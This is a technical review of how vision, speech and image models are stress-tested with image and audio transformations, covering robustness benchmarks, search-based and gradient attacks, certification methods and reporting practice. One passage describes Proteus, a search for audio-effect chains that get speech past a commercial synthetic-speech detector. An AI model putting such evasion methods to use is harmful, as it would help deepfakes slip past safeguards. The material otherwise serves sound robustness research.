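Most robustness benchmarks for vision-language models apply the same list of changes to every image instead of searching for changes. This makes models easy to compare and doesn't require access to their scores.

*VLM-RobustBench* applies 42 types of change at three strengths and 7 that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine open models. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the image, each model's worst setting lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 percentage points. Depending on the model, 64% to 91% of the mildest settings lowered accuracy by at most one point.

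How bad an image looks is a poor predictor of how hard it is for the model. Strongly darkening the image lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while the weakest version of glass blur, which jumbles nearby pixels, lowered them by 8.1. Enlarging the image and distorting its shape caused some of the largest drops. Turning the image upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 other changes did at full strength. Part of that drop may not reflect a weakness in the model, because turning the image over changes the right answer to some questions, such as which object is on top.

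The benchmark's worst-case figure is the largest drop that any single setting causes across the whole set of questions, not the drop when each image gets its own worst setting. A tester could calculate the second figure from the benchmark's existing answers, without new queries, by checking whether the model answered each of the 869 MMBench questions correctly under all 133 settings.

Sui and colleagues' benchmark, Bench-C, applies 19 image changes, such as blur, noise and compression, at five strengths each. They ran 13 models on its 849 questions, so each model answered 80,655 questions with altered images. Averaged over the models and changes, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% went from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by 7.2 points, because the newly right answers offset about two-fifths of the newly wrong ones. Of the answers that were right at first, 23% became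 wrong, which is the figure to compare with an attack success rate.

These rates would be lower on ordinary questions, because Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and kept those on which three small models' answers varied most as the images got worse. They also favoured variety in the images and questions.

Bench-C also measures changes in probability that don't change the answer. When a model stayed right, the probability of its answer fell by about 2 percentage points on average. A search can use this small drop to choose the next setting, but a benchmark that records only answers would not detect it.

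A fixed list also leaves the values between its settings untested. Bench-C shows that some answers become wrong at one strength and right again at a higher one, so testing only the strongest allowed version of each change can miss failures. A search can try values in between and combine several changes, but it gives each model a different test. A higher success rate on one model may mean that the model is weaker, or only that the search worked better on it.

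### Evolutionary and random search on vision-language models

Random search did well against an evolutionary method when failures were common. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 30 underwater photographs. The models tested, CLIP and BLIP, are open vision-language models, but the searches used only their outputs. The six transforms included rotation by up to 5 degrees, zoom by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, shear, and sideways shifts of up to 3%.

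The evolutionary method searched for small transforms that changed the output as much as possible. Yousaf and colleagues scored both methods on how well they combined small transforms with large changes in output, and ran each ten times per photograph.

| Model | Evolutionary search better | Random search better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16 photographs | 1 | 13 |
| BLIP | 11 photographs | 7 | 12 |

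A random setting of a single transform changed BLIP's count of objects 37.8% of the time. At that rate, five random draws have a 91% chance of finding a change, so a more sophisticated search method has little room to improve on random sampling.

Large changes in CLIP's confidence were much rarer. With all six transforms active, only 1.6% of random settings moved its confidence in any category by at least 5 percentage points, compared with 44.2% of settings from the evolutionary search. These percentages don't measure how many queries each search needed before its first success, but they fit the theory that guidance helps more when failures are rare.

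Both measures can count changes that aren't errors. CLIP's confidence can move by 5 points while its answer stays the same. For BLIP, zoom alone produced 38.1% of the changes that the evolutionary search found, and some of those may have been correct, because enlarging a picture by a factor of 1.3 and cropping it to its original size removes 41% of the scene, along with any fish or bottles in that part.

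### Searches over speech and sound

The same approach works for audio, where the parameters might control pitch, background noise or compression. *Proteus* (2026) describes a search for chains of audio effects that fool detectors of synthetic speech. The search could only query its target, a commercial detector from Resemble AI. It used about 110 variants of effects from 11 categories, which give about 1.3 million ordered chains of three. It dropped any chain that made the speech too hard to understand or changed the speaker's voice too much. The search found chains that got past the detector while the recording still sounded good.

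Reusing one setting can avoid a search on the paid model. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) studied models that judge whether a speaker is being sarcastic. It derived one pattern of raised pitch and irregular pauses from the errors of another family of models, then applied it unchanged to Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The pattern flipped between 4.7% and 17.1% of the answers it targeted, depending on the language and the model's other inputs. The lower figure is not far above the share of unchanged inputs whose answers varied in Duan and colleagues' tests, though those tests used images and different models. Random changes to pitch and pauses of the same size would be a better baseline.

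Speech recognition is one of the few areas where researchers have run PGD alongside a query-only search. In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) attacked the smallest version of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser. For each speech sound in a synthetic recording, their query-only evolutionary search adjusted one number that set how far the sound moved towards random noise in the speech generator's internal representation. PGD had full access to the recogniser's weights.

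The search had access only to the final transcript, but a transcript contains more information than a single label. The recogniser once transcribed "A pound of sugar costs more than eggs" as "a town of Shubber that costs more than eggs". If only the words pound, sugar, cost and egg count, the recogniser got half of them wrong, and the search could rank this recording above one with only one wrong word.

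| Method | Access | Transcripts changed | Average queries | Sound quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | Transcript only | 98% | 5,067 | 4.81 |
| SMACK | Queries only | 100% | 300 | 1.31 |
| PGD | Weights | 100% | 200 | 3.73 |

SMACK, an older method, searches over rhythm and intonation using a genetic algorithm and estimated gradients. It used few queries, but listeners found its recordings badly distorted and hard to understand, so a wrong transcript is weak evidence of how the recogniser handles normal speech.

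PGD used about a twenty-fifth as many queries as the evolutionary search, but it ran for a fixed 200 queries, while the evolutionary search continued until at least half of the important words were wrong and the recording still sounded close to the original, or until it reached 10,000 queries. The two methods also searched different spaces, and listeners rated the evolutionary search's recordings as clearer. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues attribute the better results mainly to the choice of what to vary. Measuring how much the gradients themselves help would require running PGD on the same speech-sound settings with the same stopping rule.

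## What a found failure shows, and what finding none shows

A single failure is enough to show that a model isn't robust on an image, as long as the correct label still fits the transformed image. A search is more likely than a single random draw to produce an image the label doesn't fit, because hiding the object is one way to raise the loss. Suppose the label no longer fits under 1% of the allowed settings. A single random draw would almost always give an image the label fits, but 775 draws would include about eight that it doesn't, and the image with the highest loss of all 775 could easily be one of them.

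### Whether the right answer survived

Rotations and shifts can push part of an object out of the frame. A tester can check for this by adding a border before transforming the image, as Engstrom and colleagues did. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image. Rotating the masked image loses no content and creates no new empty corners, but the mask removes about 21% of a square image.

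When Li and colleagues shifted a picture, they filled the gap with a mirror image of it. Their largest shift on CIFAR-10 was 20 pixels. If the whole shift is sideways, only 12 of the 32 columns still show the original picture, and the object may appear mostly in reflection. A wrong answer on such an image is weak evidence that the model can't handle an off-centre object.

Resampling can also remove detail. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by half a pixel turns it uniformly grey, because each new pixel averages a black one and a white one. A real camera doesn't lose detail this way when it tilts. To check whether blur explains a failure, the tester can rotate the image by the failing angle and then back, which leaves the object upright but blurs it roughly twice. If the model still gets it right, blur alone probably didn't cause the failure. Starting from a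 larger photograph and shrinking it after the rotation reduces the blur.

Some ranges are so wide that people couldn't answer reliably either. The simplest check is to repeat the search with narrower limits. Li and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 model that had 88.6% accuracy on unchanged images. Under attack, its accuracy was 65.4% with rotations of up to 10 degrees and 21.4% with rotations of up to 30. A car turned by 10 degrees is still recognizable as a car, so the failures don't all depend on extreme angles. Part of the drop from 88.6% to 65.4% could come from the blacked-out corners, which the model may not have seen in training, but the corners were black in both tests, so they can't explain the difference between the two.

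Some transforms change the right answer. A 6 rotated 180 degrees is a 9, so a classifier that answers 9 is correct and the test's label is wrong. At 90 degrees, neither answer is clearly right. Mirroring turns a left-turn arrow into a right-turn arrow, and a change of hue can turn a red traffic light green. The tester can set a separate range of transforms for each label, or change the label along with the image.

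Human review catches problems that the tester didn't foresee. Reviewers should choose from the same labels as the model, without seeing its answer, and should also label some unchanged images to show how often they make mistakes anyway. They need to review the failures that the search found, because a random sample from the allowed set would contain far fewer spoiled images.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 images right and a search finds failures on 600 of those. Worst-case accuracy appears to be at most 30%. If reviewers check 200 of the failures and reject 20, about 60 of the 600 are probably invalid, which raises the figure to 36%. With a sample of that size, the plausible range is about 34% to 39%. The rejected images may still have valid failures at other transformation settings, so the search should continue on them.

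A failure counts even if its setting lies outside the training range, but failures inside that range, like those Madan and colleagues found, are harder to excuse.

### What a run of correct answers shows

Suppose a tester draws k random settings for an image and the model gets every one right. If the failing share of the allowed set is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^k. Values of p that make the chance smaller than 5% are hard to reconcile with what happened. The largest value that remains plausible therefore satisfies (1 − p)^k = 0.05, which gives

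p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ −ln 0.05 / k ≈ 3/k

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is about 3.

| Draws without a failure | Exact 95% bound on p | 3/k |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 775 | 0.386% | 0.387% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% |

The 95% confidence applies to each image separately. Among 1,000 images, some whose failing share exceeds the bound may pass by chance. To have 95% confidence that the bound holds for all 1,000 at once, the tester has to replace 0.05 with 0.05/1,000, which raises the bound to about 9.9/k.

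The bound limits the risk from one more random draw. Worst-case accuracy depends on whether any failing setting exists, and random draws can't rule that out because 3/k never reaches zero. The region they missed could also be wide. After 775 correct answers on the rotation-and-shift test, p could still be 0.386%. A failing region of that volume could be a box covering 15.7% of each parameter's range, which is 9.4 degrees of rotation and nearly a pixel of shift along each axis.

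Even as a measure of average risk, the bound applies only to settings drawn in the same way. If a model fails only at angles between 0 and 1 degree, the failures fill 1.7% of a range from −30 to 30 degrees, and 100 uniform draws would miss them 19% of the time. But if the camera's tilt follows a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the model would fail on 8% of its images. Failures between 25 and 30 degrees fill 8.3% of the range but would affect fewer than one image in three million. A tester interested in average risk should draw from the conditions in which the model will be used.

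### Why a stalled gradient run shows less

A PGD run of 200 steps may query the model hundreds of times, but the number of queries can't be used as k in the 3/k bound, because each setting depends on the one before it and all of them lie along one path. In the two-hill example, a run that starts at −4 degrees never finds a failure, although the model fails on 38% of the range.

Only the random starting points count as independent draws, so twenty restarts without a failure limit the failing share to about 14%, with 95% confidence. With 200 steps per run and two passes per step, those restarts use 8,000 passes. If 8,000 random draws had used those passes instead and found no failure, the limit would have been about 0.04%. The restarts also show, with the same confidence, that the same PGD program would find a failure from fewer than about 14% of starting points. This second bound is useful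 if the concern is an attacker who uses that program.

The same problem affects a (1+1) search or CMA-ES once earlier results influence later draws. CMA-ES draws its first generation independently, but from a normal distribution, so a bound from that generation applies to settings drawn from that distribution and not to the allowed set as a whole.

A fixed grid doesn't give a 3/k bound, because its points aren't random and a model can fail between them. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks*, which introduced GeoRobust, reports that on ImageNet, with shifts of up to 22.4 pixels each way, accuracy was 59% under a 5,000-point grid and 57% under 4,000 random draws. The grid must therefore have missed failures on at least 2% of the images.

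A grid test can rule out failures between the tested points if there is a known limit on how fast the model's scores can change. Suppose the grid tests angles 2 degrees apart, the margin is at least 0.3 at each of them, and it can't change by more than 0.25 per degree. Every angle in the range is within 1 degree of a tested one, so the margin is at least 0.05 and the model is right throughout the range. Functions with such a limit are called Lipschitz continuous, and the limit is called a Lipschitz constant. It is hard to find a Lipschitz constant for a whole network that is both valid and small enough to be useful.

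### What a proof adds

Certification computes limits on the model's scores that hold for every setting in a range, including those nobody tried. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is higher than the highest possible score for any other, the image is proved robust. Search and proof approach worst-case accuracy from opposite sides:

share proved robust ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under search

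Images for which the search finds no failure and the verifier finds no proof remain undecided.

Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced one such verifier, DeepG, in 2019. It first bounds each pixel of the transformed image. As the angle changes, a pixel's brightness follows a curve, and DeepG encloses the curve between two straight lines. To find the lower line, it proceeds as follows:

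1. Sample some angles and fit the line that lies closest below the sampled values.
2. Calculate how far the line could rise above the curve between the samples.
3. Lower the line by that amount.

In the worked example, a pixel has brightness 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44 at angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians. The fitted line is 1.07 − 0.90φ. The calculation shows that this line could be too high by 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02. Subtracting both gives the final line, 0.97 − 0.90φ.

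For the second step, DeepG derives a Lipschitz constant for the pixel from the formulas for rotation and interpolation. Within a small interval of angles, the error can't exceed its value at the midpoint plus half the interval's width times the steepest possible slope. DeepG keeps splitting the worst interval until the limit is tight enough. Another program, DeepPoly, then carries the pixel bounds through the network layer by layer, which requires all the network's weights.

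The table gives results for networks trained to resist both the listed transform and small per-pixel changes. The percentages are shares of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, which consisted of 100 random draws.

| Images and transform | Attack found a failure | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8% | 87.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shear up to 2% | 5.6% | 54.2% | 40.2% |
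| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0% | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels | 1.0% | 77.0% | 22.0% |
| MNIST, scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness | 0% | 34.0% | 66.0% |

The first row is consistent with 74 of 100 images being classified correctly, of which 65 were proved robust, 8 had failures and one was undecided. Worst-case accuracy on those 100 images is therefore 65% or 66%, depending on the undecided image.

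In the last row, the average and worst-case evidence differ widely. The percentages suggest that the test used 100 images, so the attack made about 10,000 draws without finding a failure. With 95% confidence, the share of transformations that cause a failure, averaged over those images, is below 0.03%. But the proofs cover only 34 of the images, so worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 34% to 100%.

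Training strongly affects how many images a verifier can prove robust. With shifts of up to 2 pixels on MNIST, the attack succeeded on 4% of images for a network trained on randomly shifted digits, and DeepG proved robustness on 46.5%. Adding training against per-pixel changes reduced the attack's success to 1% and raised the proved share to 77%. The first network may have been robust on many of the images where DeepG couldn't prove it.

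Larger networks took much longer to verify. For rotations of up to 2 degrees, the average time per image was 528 seconds on a network with 312,000 neurons and 1,652 seconds on one with 558,000. Calculating the pixel bounds took only about 25 seconds.

### Faster proofs and moving cameras

Later work mostly made the proofs faster or the bounds tighter. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier for graphics processors that was 60 to 42,600 times faster than earlier ones, fast enough to use during training. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) bounds each pixel's curve above and below with several line segments instead of a single line.

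*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) kept DeepG's approach but replaced its repeated splitting with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate all at once. The time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.4 on MNIST with rotations of up to 30 degrees, and from 2,390 seconds to 7.6 on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees. Both programs proved the same number of images robust, 98 out of 100 on MNIST and 65 out of 100 on CIFAR-10. Some of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG can't use a graphics processor and ran on an older conventional processor.

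A faster verifier can divide the range into smaller pieces, which have tighter bounds. With 6-degree pieces, Cohen and colleagues proved 86 of the 100 MNIST images robust. With 1-degree pieces, they proved 98, which is every image the network classified correctly. Twelve of the images left undecided with 6-degree pieces were therefore robust, so an undecided image should not count as a failure.

The new version also works on TinyImageNet, which has small photographs and 200 labels. On a network not specially trained for rotation, it proved 18% of images robust to rotations of up to 5 degrees, taking 3.7 seconds per image. The network's accuracy on unchanged images was 59%, so even modern proofs can leave a wide gap between the images a network classifies correctly and those proved robust.

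Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the method to camera movement. When a camera moves, a formula gives the new position of every point on a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway. The formula divides by depth, so the proof has to account for places where depth could reach zero. The method assumes that the lens distortion is known and that nothing blocks the surface. If the camera turns without changing position, the formula also works for scenes that aren't flat. These proofs don't need a renderer, but they can't cover an object whose other side comes into view.

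A verifier can also prove that a model fails throughout a range of settings, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) did with DeepG. Suppose a tester proves that the model fails at every setting in a box 2 degrees wide and half a pixel across in each direction. That box fills 0.023% of the allowed set in the CIFAR-10 rotation-and-shift test, so the model must fail on at least that share of the set. This is stronger evidence than a single failing angle, which a person might never reproduce.

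### Proofs for a smoothed model

Li and colleagues' method, transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), doesn't need the model's weights, but its proof applies to a smoothed version of the model and not to the original. The smoothed model applies many random versions of a transform to an image, runs the original model on each, and returns the most likely label.

Brightness is the simplest case. The smoothed model adds a random amount to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. If the image itself becomes brighter by b, the total change follows the same bell curve centred on b. The two curves overlap, which limits how much the label probabilities can differ. If the correct label has a probability of at least P and every other label has at most Q, the answer can't change as long as

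|b| < (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(P) − Φ⁻¹(Q)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, P = 0.9 and Q = 0.1, the limit is 0.38.

This argument depends on two brightness changes combining into one. Rotations don't combine exactly, because rotating an image by 15 degrees twice blurs it more than rotating it by 30 degrees once. For rotation, Li and colleagues therefore smoothed the model with random pixel noise instead. They tested it at closely spaced angles and used a Lipschitz constant to prove that every image in between was close enough to a tested one for the answer to stay the same.

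The table gives accuracy as a percentage of all images, using the stronger of their random and adaptive attacks.

| Transform | Ordinary model, attacked | Smoothed model, attacked | Smoothed model, proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 30° | 21.4% | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet, rotation up to 30° | 37.0% | 37.8% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, scaling up to 30% | 49.8% | 36.4% | 26.4% |
| ImageNet, brightness up to 40% | 18.4% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

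For brightness, the attacks and the proof give almost the same results. For scaling, smoothing the model to make its robustness provable made it perform much worse under attack than the ordinary model.

Li and colleagues used two adaptive attacks, PGD and an improved random search, on the ordinary CIFAR-10 model. With rotations of up to 30 degrees, simple random draws left accuracy at 21.6%, and the adaptive attacks reduced it only to 21.4%. With brightness and contrast changes of up to 40%, the adaptive attacks reduced it from 21.0% to 9.6%. These figures combine the two adaptive attacks, so they don't show how much PGD contributed on its own.

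The method estimates the label probabilities from samples, so each certificate has 99.9% confidence rather than certainty. It needs only the original model's outputs, but checking 556 angles on CIFAR-10 with up to 10,000 noisy copies each could take 5.6 million queries per image, although the program stops early where it can. Those queries would cost over $13,000 at the 2018 price that Ilyas and colleagues quoted. The original model also has to tolerate the noise, which usually requires special training.

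### Global optimisation with queries alone

Unlike TSS, GeoRobust tests the original model, using only its scores. In principle, it always gets close to the worst setting eventually. With n parameters, after T iterations, the worst margin it has found is within

K · (T + 1)^(−1/n)

of the true worst, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the margin after scaling the allowed set to a cube with sides of length 1. For rotation, scaling and two shifts, n is 4, so 150 iterations give a gap of up to 0.29K. If K is 10, the true worst margin could be 2.9 lower than the worst one found. Halving the gap takes about 16 times as many iterations.

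GeoRobust has no value for K, so to decide whether an image is "verified", it uses the steepest slope measured between tested settings to estimate how much lower the margin could fall inside the box with the worst result so far. The estimate is wrong if the margin changes faster than that slope between tested settings, or if the true worst setting is in another box. For a real network, the result is therefore closer to a careful estimate than to the provable guarantee the paper claims.

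GeoRobust searches very efficiently. On ImageNet with all four parameters, its reported accuracy was 46% after about 1,300 queries per image. A grid search needed 100,000 queries to reach 46%, and 8,000 random draws reached 49%. GeoRobust's figure counts only images that passed its estimate, so it may exclude some for which it found no actual failure.

A benchmark of 18 ImageNet models reported accuracy under GeoRobust's attack separately from GeoRobust's estimate. With rotations of up to 20 degrees, scaling of up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels, one large transformer had 65.6% accuracy under attack and 58.2% by the estimate. Swin, another transformer, had 34.6% and 13.2%. Accuracy under attack is a valid upper limit on worst-case accuracy if the failures are fair, but the estimate is not a proven minimum.

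*Global Truncated Loss Minimization for Robust and Threshold-Resilient Geometric Estimation* (2026) describes the same weakness in DIRECT, the optimiser that GeoRobust builds on. DIRECT calculates no bounds, and its guarantee doesn't hold for functions that aren't Lipschitz continuous. The error of Theau and Ducoffe's runway system could be one such function, because it can jump.

A more recent method replaces the search over several parameters with a search along a single line that winds through the whole allowed set. Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, applied it to large ImageNet models and video classifiers. Because the method only estimates how fast the output can change along the line, it can stop at a local minimum and wrongly report that a model is robust. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under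 which this can't happen, and found no wrong results on a large set of benchmarks. Cohen and colleagues still class the method as unsound because it doesn't guarantee a correct result in general.

### What a report should state

Along with the limits of the allowed set, a report should give the formula for the transform, the order of its steps, the interpolation method and how the program fills empty areas, because small differences in these details matter. For example, the formula printed in the GeoRobust paper multiplies only some of the rotation terms by the scaling factor, so an angle of 20 degrees with a factor of 0.9 turns the image by 22 degrees. The report should also explain why the right answer stays the same throughout the set and state how many failures the reviewers rejected.

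The budget should count every run of the model on an image, including runs used for restarts, gradient estimates and confirming a failure. A report should give the maximum number of runs allowed per image and the average number used, with separate averages for images where the search found a failure and images where it didn't. It should also state whether the search stopped at the first failure. For PGD, it should give the number of restarts, the distribution of starting points and the step size, and say whether a failure at any step counted or only one at the final step.

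Recording the random seed lets someone else repeat the same draws. Results for individual images can vary a lot between seeds, even when the overall accuracy looks stable. If a model fails on 1% of settings for each of many images, two searches of 100 draws with different seeds will disagree about whether a failure exists for about 46% of the images. A tester who runs ten seeds and counts a failure from any of them has run one search with ten times the budget, and should report it that way.

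Testers should report their rule for confirming a failure, including how many times they repeated the query and how many wrong answers they required. If a model gets an image wrong on 30% of runs, requiring at least one wrong answer in two repeats would confirm the failure 51% of the time, while requiring at least three in five would confirm it 16% of the time.
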